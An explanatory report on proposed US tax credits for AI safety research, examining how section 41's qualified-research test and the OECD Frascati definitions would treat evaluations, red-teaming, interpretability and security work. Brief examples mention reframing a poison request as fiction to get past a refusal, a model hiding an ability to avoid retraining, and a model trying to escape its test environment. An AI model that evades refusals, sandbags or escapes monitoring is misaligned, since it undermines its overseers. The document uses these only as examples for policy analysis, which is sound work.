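# What should count as AI safety research for a tax credit

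## What would an AI safety research credit pay for, and who has proposed one?

An AI safety research credit is a proposed tax break for companies that build advanced AI models. A company would subtract from its tax bill a share of what it spent on research to make its systems less likely to cause harm. There are two developed proposals, both American. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published one in March 2025, and law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel published the other in the SMU Law Review in 2026. No country appears to have enacted such a credit.

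Developers, the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, spend most of their research money on capabilities, meaning work that lets a model do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research is meant to make a model less likely to cause harm. Some work, called dual-use, does both, and that overlap is much of what makes a safety credit hard to write.

Four activities come up repeatedly as candidates for the credit. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. According to Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, OpenAI assessed how persuasive its GPT-4o model was and found after launch that it exceeded the company's own standard for harmful persuasion. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault before release. A tester might ask a chatbot how to make a poison, get a refusal, and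 ask again in the form of a scene from a novel. Interpretability is research into how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a chatbot flatters a user instead of correcting a mistake, then check whether suppressing the pattern stops the flattery. Security work keeps outsiders from stealing a model or tampering with it, for instance by restricting which employees can copy the file that holds its trained parameters.

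### How a tax credit works

A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes, whereas a deduction or exemption reduces its taxable income. The US corporate tax rate is 21%, so a company with $100 million of profit owes $21 million. A $1 million deduction would lower that bill by $210,000, while a $1 million credit would lower it by $1 million.

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, outlines an extra tax deduction, which is a weaker incentive than a credit. A company would deduct a safety researcher's salary as usual and then deduct another 50% of it. At a 21% tax rate, the extra deduction would be worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, compared with 25 cents for a 25% credit.

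Firms in the United States already deduct research costs and can also claim the research credit, section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code. *Bad Breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, puts the combined saving at more than $100 billion in 2021. The credit has two main versions, with headline rates of 20% and 14%, but firms calculate it only on spending above a base amount. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, estimates an average effective rate of 8.2% after accounting for the base. Qualifying expenditure, the spending a firm may count, includes researchers' wages, supplies and part of what the firm pays contractors.

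Section 41, the existing research credit, does not distinguish safety from capabilities. Work passes its four-part test, roughly, if a firm is experimenting to resolve a technical uncertainty about a product or process. Teaching a model to write better code and teaching it to refuse to write malware earn the same rate if both pass the test. Developers also want the credit for ordinary model building. Bloomberg Tax's opinion piece *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports OpenAI's request that Treasury let rented computing capacity qualify more easily. The research credit therefore makes all of this work cheaper, but it doesn't make safety work cheaper relative to capabilities work, as a safety credit would.

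### Why subsidise safety separately?

The usual case for subsidising research is that other people benefit from it without paying. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that society typically gains two to four times what the firm doing the research gains. It also notes that rivals racing to the same discovery may together spend too much, though the evidence across the economy is that the benefits to others outweigh this.

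Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one way underinvestment in safety could arise. A model provider sells access to several competing firms, and accidents cost those firms money. The provider gains from a safer model only through the access fees it can negotiate, so it captures only part of the benefit and may invest too little. Competition, however, generally pushes the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. This is an argument for subsidising the developer rather than everyone who uses its model. But Tsoy considered only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output and bad advice, and not catastrophic risks.

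*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes exploratory safety research from work on existing safety methods, some of which firms have extensively refined and use in current products. Exploratory research has large upfront costs and also benefits competitors, so firms probably do too little of it. A credit that paid equally for both would spend some of its money on refinements that firms already have reason to fund.

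The Congressional Research Service estimates that the efficient tax credit rate for research in general is 14% if society gains twice what the firm does, and 21% if society gains four times as much. A 25% credit is above both, so the case for it depends on safety research benefiting outsiders even more than ordinary research does. That is a judgement rather than an estimate, but it is plausible because a developer that prevents a disaster cannot charge the people it protected.

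### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

In a two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for a 25% credit on research into AI security and responsible development. The memo listed eight fields, from technical alignment (making systems act in line with human values) to data privacy. Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit and could consult other agencies about definitions. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a review. The group's starting point was a promise OpenAI made in 2023 and did not keep. OpenAI said it would give 20% of its computing capacity to a new team working on severe risks from AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later.

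To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on the listed research than in the previous year, publish its findings, with redactions allowed, and maintain a public safety framework, a document setting out how it assesses and manages the risks of its models. Haykel, writing for the group after the memo, made the framework condition more demanding by adding "if-then" statements, which commit the developer to a stated action if a model crosses a given threshold of dangerous capability. Haykel also observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks, so the most likely claimants would already meet much of this condition.

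In Haykel's worked example, an imaginary developer called Matrix has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25% credit on that spending is worth $10 million. Haykel then describes the $10 million as the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which is a different and much smaller benefit. Matrix would owe $210 million without any incentive, $200 million with a $10 million credit, and $207.9 million if $10 million of its income were exempt.

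The previous-year condition can also be read two ways. Suppose Matrix spent $35 million the year before. If the condition is only a threshold, Matrix earns the credit on the whole $40 million, as in Haykel's example. If the credit covers only the increase, it applies to $5 million.

| Reading | Calculation | Tax saved | Share of the $40m spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on all spending | 25% × $40m | $10m | 25% |
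| Exempt income | 21% × $10m | $2.1m | 5.25% |
| Credit on the increase only | 25% × $5m | $1.25m | about 3% |

The memo proposes a "tax credit", so a drafter should drop the language of exemption, but the baseline is harder to fix.

As a threshold, it creates a cliff. Matrix gets nothing if it spends $35 million again, but nearly $8.8 million if it spends $35.1 million. If it spends $40 million, the government gives up $10 million of revenue in a year when research rose by $5 million, so at least half of that money would pay for something other than added research. Economists would say the credit has poor additionality, meaning that too little of the subsidy pays for work that would not otherwise have happened.

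Paying only for the increase in research spending removes nearly all of the incentive. If Matrix spends an extra dollar on research this year, it gets 25 cents. But that also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents if spending is still growing. Matrix gains only the use of 25 cents for a year, worth about one cent at 5% interest.

The research credit has a milder form of this problem. In its 14% version, a dollar spent today raises the base in each of the next three years, which lowers the effective rate to about 8%. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the credit had failed to reward only additional research, and that it targets such research no better than a flat credit would. A safety credit could instead use a fixed baseline, such as average spending in the three years before enactment, so that an extra dollar would not reduce later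 credits. But in a fast-growing industry, spending would soon far exceed any fixed baseline, and the credit would again pay for work that companies had planned anyway.

A credit is also worth nothing, at least at first, to a company that owes no tax. The research credit belongs to a group of business credits that can offset only about three-quarters of a company's income tax. A company can carry the unused portion back one year or forward up to 20. Small start-ups can use the research credit against payroll tax, but only if their annual receipts are $5 million or less, which rules out any large developer. Haykel suggested in a footnote that loss-making developers could receive a refundable credit, which the government pays out in cash, or one they could transfer or trade. For a developer that expects years of losses, these options could matter more than the credit's rate.

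### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, because the companies keep the profits while the public bears the gravest risks. Rules that would force companies to bear those risks are politically infeasible while US policymakers see AI as a race with China. A tax credit can make safety research profitable without making capabilities research unprofitable.

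Proponents of an AI safety research credit model it on the orphan drug credit, which Congress created in 1983 to encourage treatments for diseases too rare to be profitable. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that a credit could work even though AI companies are rich, because drug companies were not short of money either. In Arbel's view, the orphan drug credit worked by changing where they spent the next dollar. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its risk team 20% of the company's computing capacity but gave it only 1% to 2%. A credit would matter when a research director decides which team gets the next engineers or cluster of chips.

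The hundreds of orphan drugs approved since 1983, which Arbel cites, are weak evidence for what a 25% credit could do alone. The Orphan Drug Act also gave the drugs' makers seven years of market exclusivity, and for most of the years since 1983 the credit was 50%, twice today's rate.

A drafter could use the current drug credit as a template. Under section 45C of the Internal Revenue Code, *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, a company can claim 25% of its qualifying testing costs but can't also claim the research credit on those costs. Americans for Responsible Innovation said only that its credit should "complement" existing incentives. If all of Matrix's $40 million already earned the research credit at the average effective rate, the company would be getting about $3.3 million. With a bar on double claims, the safety credit would add about $6.7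 million instead of $10 million.

Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the 2025 draft of the article, described a list of verifiable kinds of spending that would qualify: alignment research, tests of resistance to attack, interpretability, and training staff in secure design. Staff training is a safety expense but hardly research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accepted that AI safety has no equivalent of the clear regulatory endpoints in drug development. They proposed starting with broad but verifiable categories and refining them as the field matured, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capabilities work in the meantime. Arbel concedes that the most serious objection is that real safety work is hard to separate from general capability development, and says that the article's attestation and audit mechanisms are designed to address it.

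The draft abstract, which TaxProf Blog reproduced in *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), combined the research credit with tax credits for customers who buy safe AI products, escalating penalties for non-compliance, and a plan to spend the penalty revenue on public safety research. The published abstract describes three mechanisms instead of four: the research credit, the consumer incentives, and a clawback of tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. The clawback would make the credit less certain for a company planning a long research programme, since a later accident could cost it money it had already counted on.

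### The state of legislation

Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package. The group reasoned that Republicans had almost no appetite for new AI regulation but might accept a financial incentive. Congress passed the package that summer as Public Law 119-21, without a safety credit. The law did favour research in general, and the Joint Economic Committee of Congress described it as tilting after-tax returns towards research, investment and start-ups.

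No bill introduced since then appears to contain a safety credit either. The tax credits that do appear in AI bills have other purposes. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* describes one bill with a 30% credit for training employees to use AI, capped at $2,500 per employee a year, and another with a 50% credit for cybersecurity training. Senator Bernie Sanders took the opposite approach in June 2026 with a bill that builds on a proposal to tax the equity of AI companies, as the proposal's originators explain in the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*.

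Lawmakers have already drafted a research credit for a single subject. A House bill from July 2025 would give small businesses a 10% credit for research on preventing or treating harm from fentanyl, methamphetamine and other dangerous drugs (summarised in Congress.wiki, 2025). The bill lists the drugs covered, lets federal authorities add more, and requires a review after five years.

Abroad, South Korea has gone furthest in writing AI into a research credit, but the credit favours AI in general rather than AI safety. *연구 및 인력개발비에 대한 세액공제*, a guide to the credit from the Ministry of SMEs and Startups, lists AI, semiconductors and vaccines among the "national strategic technologies", with AI included since 2025. A draft rule from the Ministry of Economy and Finance, *조세특례제한법 시행규칙 일부개정령안*, would extend related support to data centres that mainly provide AI services.

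Britain or the United States could instead offer a tax incentive to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) has an open question on whether either country will enact one before 2029. Unlike both American proposals, which pay for research whether or not it succeeds, this incentive would pay for a result.

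## Which AI safety work would pass the US test for qualified research?

The simplest way to define research for a safety credit would be to borrow the definition in the research credit, which the IRS and the courts have applied for decades. Section 41(d) sets four conditions, and work must meet all of them:

1. The company could deduct the cost as research expenditure.
2. The research seeks information that is technological in nature.
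3. The company intends to use the information to develop or improve a business component, which means a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that it sells, leases, licenses or uses in its own business.
4. Substantially all of the research activities form a process of experimentation, and their purpose is a new or improved function, performance, reliability or quality.

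Treasury sets out the details in a regulation, *§ 1.41-4 Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, which is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Four kinds of work show how the test applies to AI safety. Researchers study how a model's internal activity changes when it flatters a user, with no product in mind. Engineers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A security team hardens the servers that hold the model's weights (its trained parameters). A policy team writes a document stating which risks would stop a release.

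| Work | Research expenditure | Technological information | Business component | Process of experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study, no product in view | Doubtful | The methods pass | Fails | Fails, despite real experiments |
| Training a model to refuse | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the team compares methods and keeps records |
| Hardening servers | Passes for new designs only | Passes | Passes | Passes for new designs only |
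| Drafting a safety policy | Fails | Fails | Arguable | Fails |

### Research expenditure

Congress changed the deduction for research in 2025. According to Tax Notes' *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After OBBBA* (2025), companies could deduct research costs immediately from 1954 until 2022, when they had to start spreading them over five years. Section 174A of the Internal Revenue Code restores the immediate deduction for domestic research, including software development, in tax years that begin after 2024 (PwC, *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities*, 2025). Foreign research stays under the old section 174, which requires companies to spread its cost over 15 years (U.S. Code, *§ 174. Amortization of research and experimental expenditures*). Foreign research can't earn the credit, so a developer with an interpretability team in London would get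 none for the work done there.

A company that claims the research credit must either reduce its section 174A deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a smaller credit, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). At a 21% tax rate, a $10 million credit is therefore worth $7.9 million. Anyone drafting a safety credit would have to decide whether to copy this rule, which would reduce a 25% credit to an effective rate of slightly less than 20%.

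Treasury's regulation on qualified research still cited section 174 in August 2026. This probably matters little, because section 174A uses the same phrase, "research or experimental expenditures", so the older interpretations should still apply. Under those interpretations, a cost counts if the work is meant to remove uncertainty about whether a product can be developed or improved, how to do it, or what design to use.

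Refusal training fits this description well. A developer may know that it can train a model to refuse requests for nerve agents but not know which training method will do this while still letting the model help with a student's chemistry homework. Designing a new way to isolate the servers that hold a model's weights can involve the same kind of uncertainty, but installing a commercial firewall according to the vendor's instructions does not.

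Routine uncertainty is not enough to make work qualify as research. In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), a case about a shipbuilder, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit distinguished investigative uncertainty about a product's concept from the routine uncertainty of building anything, such as which screws will hold a panel. Much of a security team's work involves only the routine kind, such as applying updates, replacing passwords and working out why a login has stopped working. A policy team's work would not qualify either, even if it involves a lot of uncertainty, because it is not research in the "experimental or laboratory sense" that the rules require.

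### Technological information

Information is technological if the experiments used to discover it rely fundamentally on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. Most technical safety work easily meets this condition. Under the eCFR rules, a company doesn't have to discover anything that skilled people in its field don't already know, and its project doesn't have to succeed. Both small refinements to an established safety method and exploratory research can therefore qualify.

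The IRS has tried to read the condition more strictly. In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019), the U.S. Tax Court considered a flour producer's claim for research credits of $122,424 and $116,246 for two consecutive years. The IRS argued that Siemer could not have done engineering research because it employed nobody with an engineering degree. The judge rejected that argument but still expected Siemer to explain which scientific principles its work relied on. For several projects, the company merely asserted that it had used engineering, biology or physics, and those projects did not qualify.

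An AI developer should find this requirement easier to meet than a flour mill did. A team that trains a model to refuse harmful requests can describe its algorithm, data and measurements, all of which belong to computer science. A policy team has more difficulty because its choice of how much risk to accept depends on law, ethics and business judgement, even if technical evidence informs that choice. Studies of how people respond to a chatbot raise a separate problem because section 41 excludes social science research.

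### Does interpretability lack a business component?

A model that a developer sells access to is clearly a business component, and so is software that the developer uses to protect its servers. A safety policy might also count as a "process" used in the company's business, though it would still fail the other conditions. Interpretability research is harder to classify.

The closest precedent is Siemer's work on wheat hybrids. The company collected new varieties of wheat from breeders, milled them and tested whether they would suit its current or future products. The U.S. Tax Court found no business component because Siemer had only a general hope that the results would be useful for some product, and could not identify a product or process that it was trying to develop or improve.

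An interpretability team that studies flattery to understand models better is in a similar position. It might argue that the work will make future models safer, much as Siemer hoped that a new wheat would suit some future flour. The problem also affects the other conditions, because Treasury defines both the search for information and the process of experimentation in terms of uncertainty about a business component. Even a carefully controlled study can therefore fail the experimentation condition if the researchers weren't trying to build anything.

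The precedent has limits, though, because Siemer was testing other people's wheat, while an interpretability team usually studies its own company's model and often invents the methods it uses. Those methods can be the business component, since the statutory list includes a "technique" that a company uses in its own business. For example, if the team wants a detector that will flag flattery whenever the company tests a new model, the detector is a technique the company will use in its business, so the study has a component. The team could also name the next model as the component if it intends to use the findings to change how that model is trained.

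Interpretability research can qualify, but a study fails the test if nobody can say how the company meant to use the results. A study of how a tiny model adds numbers would probably fail if its only purpose was to learn how such models work. A study of a rival's published model might also fail, unless the developer planned to use the method on its own models.

Whether a study qualifies may depend on a paragraph in the project plan, because the condition is about what the company intended. A study can meet it even if the detector never works. A developer could write "to improve detection of flattery in our next model" at the top of most interpretability plans, and an IRS examiner would struggle to prove otherwise. Researchers who honestly describe their work as curiosity would lose the credit. That is an awkward result for a safety credit, because exploratory work most needs the subsidy.

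Congress does support some research without a product. The *Internal Revenue Code* includes a separate 20% credit for certain basic research payments, but a company has to pay cash to a qualified outside organisation under a written agreement, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §41*. A developer might therefore get a credit for paying a university to do the flattery study but not for doing the same study itself. Lawmakers would have to relax the business component condition for a safety credit to cover in-house studies of this kind.

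### The process of experimentation and the 80% rule

In a process of experimentation, a company starts with uncertainty about a business component, identifies at least one alternative that might resolve it, and evaluates that alternative, for example by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. In one of Treasury's software examples, a company needs to spread incoming requests across several web servers, and its work doesn't qualify because it picks a standard method without testing any others. In another, the work qualifies because the existing methods can't handle the company's unpredictable traffic, so it designs several new ones and tests them against each other.

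A team that trains a model on a standard set of refusals and only checks that it refuses is like the company that picked a standard method. The work would qualify if the team compared several training methods and measured how often each version refused dangerous requests and harmless ones. According to the eCFR examples, comparing vendors' server security products and buying the best one doesn't qualify, however carefully the company does it. But a team's work could qualify if it designed and tested several ways to let a model answer customers while preventing any single employee from copying its weights.

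"Substantially all" means at least 80% of the research activities on a business component. A company can measure this by cost or on another reasonable basis that it applies consistently. The calculation is a fraction:

- The top of the fraction is research activity that forms part of a process of experimentation.
- The bottom is all research activity on the component whose cost is deductible as research and which no exclusion rules out.

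In Treasury's example, a carmaker redesigns a car's hood to meet government fuel economy standards, and 85% of the work is designing and testing alternatives. All of the work can qualify, including the other 15%. If the share had been 75%, the project as a whole would not have qualified, although the company could still have tried to claim for a smaller part of the car.

Activity within the 20% margin must itself be deductible research that no exclusion covers, so a developer can't use the margin to claim policy work. If Matrix, the imaginary developer in Haykel's example, spent $8.5 million comparing refusal methods and $1.5 million on other technical research for the same model, the full $10 million could qualify. Another $1 million for lawyers to write the model's safety policy would count toward neither the fraction nor the credit.

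### What the courts accept as proof

The company has to prove that it meets each condition, and courts have rejected claims for work that looked much like research. Siemer tried adding ozone at several stages of milling to kill microorganisms, compared treated and untreated grain, and tested the flour for bacteria and flavour. The U.S. Tax Court rejected the project because Siemer did not explain what theory it was testing or how it had changed the process in response to its results. The judge wanted evidence of a methodical plan in which the company tested a hypothesis, analysed the data, refined the hypothesis and tested it again. Siemer had recipes, test orders and lab results, but many had no date or author.

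The shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal* claimed the credit for 11 vessels of types it had never built, and the case depended on two of them, a tanker and a dry dock. The company argued that its work must have been mostly experimental because the vessels were mostly new. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, since the 80% rule measures what employees did, not how much of the product is new. A technician had estimated that 87% of the time spent building the tanker went on items that differed from an earlier tanker, but that is little evidence of how much of the time involved testing alternatives.

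The company had also estimated what share of each office employee's time went to research, without keeping records of that time or dividing it between vessels. Its lead engineer spent much of his time on customers and management. The judges accepted that some parts of both vessels might have qualified by themselves, but the records were not detailed enough to separate them. They upheld the denial of the credit for every vessel.

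AI developers could easily repeat these mistakes. A developer who claimed that no one had trained a model this way before would be making the shipbuilder's argument about novelty. Safety researchers often move between projects, so a manager's year-end guess that someone spent 60% of her time on refusals would be weak evidence. Training runs usually leave dated logs, which would help, but developers would still need to add a short record of what the team expected, what it learned and why it tried something else.

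One part of the shipbuilding decision helps AI companies. The Tax Court had ruled that wages for building a prototype could never count as experimentation, even if the company built the prototype to test it. Under that rule, the tanker scored at most 19.6%. The appeals court held that building a prototype can count if the company uses it to evaluate alternatives.

Suppose Matrix pays engineers $8 million to build and train trial versions of a model and $1 million to test them. If only the testing counted, it would make up 11% of the spending and the project would fail. If Matrix trained the versions to compare refusal methods, all $9 million could count. Training the final model with a method the developer has already chosen would be harder to defend, because it looks more like production.

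EY (2023) warned that the appeals court's emphasis on the scientific method may conflict with Treasury's regulation, under which more depends on the circumstances of each case. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and several of the largest AI developers are in California. But the Tax Court, which hears cases from the whole country, used the same standard in *Siemer Milling*, so a developer would be unwise to plan around a looser one.

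### Does "reliability or quality" already cover safety?

Experiments must aim at a new or improved function, performance, reliability or quality. Safety isn't on the list, but safety work usually fits one of these categories. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison, and keeps refusing when the user rephrases the request as fiction, is more reliable than one that gives in. Refusal could also count as a new function. For server security, the business component is the security system, and a system that stops more intruders performs better.

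Earlier cases and examples support this reading. Siemer heated flour partly to reduce bacteria, which is effectively a safety aim, and the court faulted the company's records, not its purpose. The fuel economy standards in Treasury's hood example were meant to benefit the public as well as the driver. The rule also doesn't require customers to prefer the improved product. The developer can treat refusal as an improvement in quality even if a customer who wants the poison recipe would consider the refusing model worse.

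The test's wording fits two kinds of safety work less well. The first is work on how a model expresses itself. Treasury excludes work on style, taste, cosmetic or seasonal design, so a project that makes refusals more polite without changing what the model refuses might be excluded. The second is research on risks that don't belong to any particular product, such as how several companies' AI systems might interact in a financial market. A developer could study that question without improving the quality of its own model, in which case the research would again lack a business component.

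A safety project's purpose will rarely disqualify it if the project has a business component and involves real experiments. The government didn't dispute the shipbuilder's purposes, even though it fought the rest of the claim through an appeal.

### Software for internal use

Software that a company builds mainly to run its own administration faces a stricter test. Treasury's list of administrative functions covers financial management, human resources and support services, and it includes several that sound like AI safety: risk management, government compliance and security services. To earn the credit, such software must meet the usual four conditions and three more:

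- It must be innovative, meaning that it would cut costs, increase speed or bring some other measurable improvement that is substantial and economically significant.
- It must involve significant economic risk. The company commits substantial resources and, for technical reasons, seriously doubts that it will recover them within a reasonable time.
- The company can't buy software that would do the job without major modification.

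The test applies differently to a developer's monitoring tools depending on what they monitor. A filter that blocks customers' dangerous requests is part of the service the developer sells, so it should have to pass only the ordinary test. A tool that watches an experimental model for attempts to break out of its test environment would probably also avoid the stricter test for internal software, because the eCFR rules exempt software that a company develops for use in qualified research. This exemption applies only if the experiments themselves qualify.

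A tool that monitors employees for signs that someone is copying the model's weights is less likely to qualify because it looks like security software. But Treasury's examples of security services are video surveillance and protection of physical assets from fire and theft, so a developer could argue that guarding weights is closer to protecting the product than to running the office. That argument would be weaker for a program that compiles incident reports for a regulator, because government compliance is on Treasury's list.

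The economic risk condition is a poor fit for this kind of software. It makes sense for a company that hopes to recover its money through savings or revenue. But a tool that prevents the theft of a dangerous model produces no revenue, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The developer could try to estimate the losses it avoided, but an examiner might reasonably ask for evidence that a theft would have happened. The more a tool protects the public rather than the company, the harder it is to show that it is economically significant for the company.

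If Matrix spends $2 million on research for a system that monitors both employees and customers' requests, the regulation presumes that the system is for internal use. Matrix can separate out any part that serves only customers and apply the ordinary test to it. If it can't separate the parts but reasonably expects customers to account for at least 10% of the use, it may count 25% of the cost, or $500,000, as long as the research meets the other conditions. Matrix must have had that expectation when it began building the software, so a developer that first considers its tax claim at the end of the year may be too late.

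### Other exclusions

Work done after commercial production begins doesn't qualify, and Treasury counts "debugging flaws" as such work. That could exclude a good deal of safety work, since users often find ways around a model's safeguards only after its release, and fixing these weaknesses in a model already on sale looks like debugging. A new project to build a more resistant version can still qualify, because Treasury treats an improved product as a new business component. Developers would therefore have a reason to save fixes for the next version, or at least to describe them as part of it. A safety credit should probably drop this exclusion for security and refusal work so that it doesn't reward developers for waiting.

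A developer also can't claim for adapting an existing product to one customer's needs, such as adjusting a content filter for a particular bank, or for copying an existing product from public information. Rebuilding a rival's safeguard from its published description therefore wouldn't count, though experiments to improve on it might. Management studies, staff training programmes, market research and routine data collection are ineligible too. This rules out most of the safety policy team's work, and also training in secure design, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's draft included in eligible spending, according to Narotzki. The law also excludes research that someone else funds and routine quality control, and the second of these exclusions matters for evaluations and red-teaming.

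### What the test cannot separate

The four-part test gives sensible results for refusal training, server security and policy drafting. A developer can claim the cost of designing a new defence but not of buying one, and can't claim lawyers' or managers' time. Courts have set strict record-keeping requirements, but a developer can meet them. A safety credit could adopt most of these rules and correct how they treat interpretability and work after release.

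Research can pass the test whether or not it makes a model safer. Suppose Matrix wants to sell a less restricted version of its model to companies that test computer security. Its engineers compare five ways of removing the model's refusals, record the results and refine the best one. They face technical uncertainty, rely on computer science, improve a product and run a process of experimentation. The work qualifies on the same grounds as the project that taught the model to refuse, because a less restricted model has a new function.

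This is because Congress wanted the research credit to encourage business research in general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022), critics complain that the credit doesn't focus enough on projects with high returns to society. A safety credit would exist to support such projects. The obvious change is to the list of permitted purposes, where a drafter could replace "function, performance, reliability or quality" with something about reducing harm. But a model that makes fewer mistakes may also cause less harm, so the new wording would have to exclude a lot of capabilities research that the old wording was written to include.

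## Does the OECD's definition of research fit AI safety better?

The main alternative to the US test comes from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the manual so that governments can count research spending in the same way. The manual's definition doesn't require research to aim at a product, which is a clear advantage for AI safety because the interpretability study that failed the US test would pass. But its novelty requirement is stricter, which would exclude some useful safety work, and it doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research.

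The OECD published the first edition of the Frascati Manual in 1963 and has revised it six times. The 2015 edition is still current. The manual isn't binding, but many governments have adopted or adapted its definitions, including in tax rules. Borrowing them saves a government from writing its own and lets companies use much the same records for tax claims and official surveys. However, the OECD cautions that it wrote the definitions for measurement. Companies have more reason to stretch a definition in a tax claim, where a generous reading can be worth millions, than in a survey, where they gain little from it.

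### The five criteria and three types of research

The OECD defines research and development as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", including work that finds new uses for existing knowledge. An activity must meet five criteria:

- **Novel:** It aims at new findings. For a company, they must be new to the business and not already in use in its industry.
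- **Creative:** It pursues ideas or hypotheses that aren't obvious. Routine changes to a product don't count.
- **Uncertain:** At the outset, nobody knows exactly what the work will produce or what it will cost.
- **Systematic:** The company plans and budgets for the work, and records both the process and the outcome.
- **Transferable or reproducible:** Other researchers could use or repeat the results. A company may keep them secret as long as it records them for its own researchers.

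The manual also divides research into three types. Basic research seeks knowledge, such as how flattery arises inside a model, without a particular use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a practical aim, such as a way to detect flattery. Experimental development uses and adds to existing knowledge to make or improve a product, for instance by building the detector into the next model.

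The OECD recognises that companies do basic research too. It uses the term "oriented basic research" for work that companies or universities expect to help with future problems they can't yet specify. Much interpretability research fits that description. Under section 41, however, the flour mill's wheat project did not qualify, because a general hope of future usefulness was not enough.

A drafter could use the OECD's three types of R&D to set a higher credit rate for basic research, which companies have less reason to fund themselves. But a single interpretability project may move from one type to another within a year, and the OECD accepts that some projects need to be split between types. A large difference in rates would encourage developers to describe applied work as basic.

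### Three safety projects

Suppose a developer runs three projects. In the first, researchers test a model for deceptive behaviour by giving it a reason to hide an ability, such as a memo saying that any model that does well at chemistry will be retrained. They then look for deliberately wrong answers. A second team repeats a rival laboratory's published experiment, in which a new training method reduced flattery. A third team writes a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy.

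| Criterion | Search for deception | Replication | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Passes if it seeks undocumented behaviour | Doubtful if it only confirms the result | Usually fails |
| Creative | Passes if the hypotheses aren't obvious | Doubtful for an exact copy | Passes only for a new method |
| Uncertain | Passes | Passes | Passes only for unresolved technical questions |
| Systematic | Passes with a plan, budget and records | Passes with the same | Passes with the same |
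| Transferable or reproducible | Passes | Passes | Passes if others could reuse the method |

The search for deception is the easiest to classify as research. The OECD counts research with negative results, so the developer could still claim the credit if the model turned out to be honest. If the credit paid only for finding deception, researchers would have a reason to find it. Running the same established test on every new model would be harder to justify as research.

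The OECD's novelty criterion could discourage replication. It excludes copying and reverse engineering, but a project to reproduce an existing result can be novel if it finds potential discrepancies. On a strict reading, a replication would qualify for the credit only if it found one. For a developer that expects a 30% chance of finding a discrepancy, a 25% credit would have an expected value of only 7.5% of the project's cost. The developer would also have a reason to report discrepancies that weren't there.

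A more sensible reading would judge a replication by what the team set out to learn. Whether a training method works on a different or much larger model is usually an open question, and either answer adds to knowledge. A safety credit should state that such replications count, because other developers may rely on the original result. The US test depends on whether the developer means to use the result in its business, so it would exclude a replication done only to check a rival's claim.

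The safety case probably wouldn't count as research. The OECD counts prototypes that test risky technical ideas, but not pre-production units that a company builds to obtain a certification. A document that assembles existing test results to justify a release is more like a pre-production unit. But the OECD also counts new methods for performing common tasks, so if a team had to invent a way to show that a model wasn't hiding dangerous abilities, that work could qualify, even though writing up the final argument wouldn't.

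One example in the OECD's manual might support a slightly broader reading of the definition. Adding lessons from practical experience to a passenger aircraft's maintenance manual can count as research if it is part of a research project. A developer could argue that its safety case similarly records what its researchers learned. The argument would be convincing for the technical sections but weak for the lawyers' contributions.

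### The OECD's guidance on machine learning

In February 2025 the OECD released a draft annex, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*, for comment. It has since published a final version under the same title, as complementary guidance to the 2015 manual. The guidance covers machine learning, but the OECD doesn't appear to have issued any on AI safety research specifically.

The draft applies the five criteria to each phase of a machine-learning project. In most cases, the OECD considers designing and training a model to be experimental development at best, even if the engineers call it research. It makes an exception for a separate project devoted solely to studying a model's features, which describes interpretability fairly well. The presumption against qualifying is strongest for monitoring and maintaining a released model, although building a new automated monitoring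 system can be a research project by itself.

The draft also warns that automation may turn parts of machine-learning development into routine work. The 2015 manual treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires a researcher to contribute to every project. A developer could meet that requirement if a researcher chose the hypotheses and an AI system ran the experiments. The requirement would be harder to meet if the system also chose the hypotheses, however useful the results were for safety.

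Tax authorities can apply criteria like these generously. In an Australian example from the draft, a company trains a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. The company can treat its rounds of training and testing as research because experts couldn't have predicted which combination of variables would work. Much capabilities research would also qualify by that standard, since developers rarely know in advance which training method will produce a better coding model.

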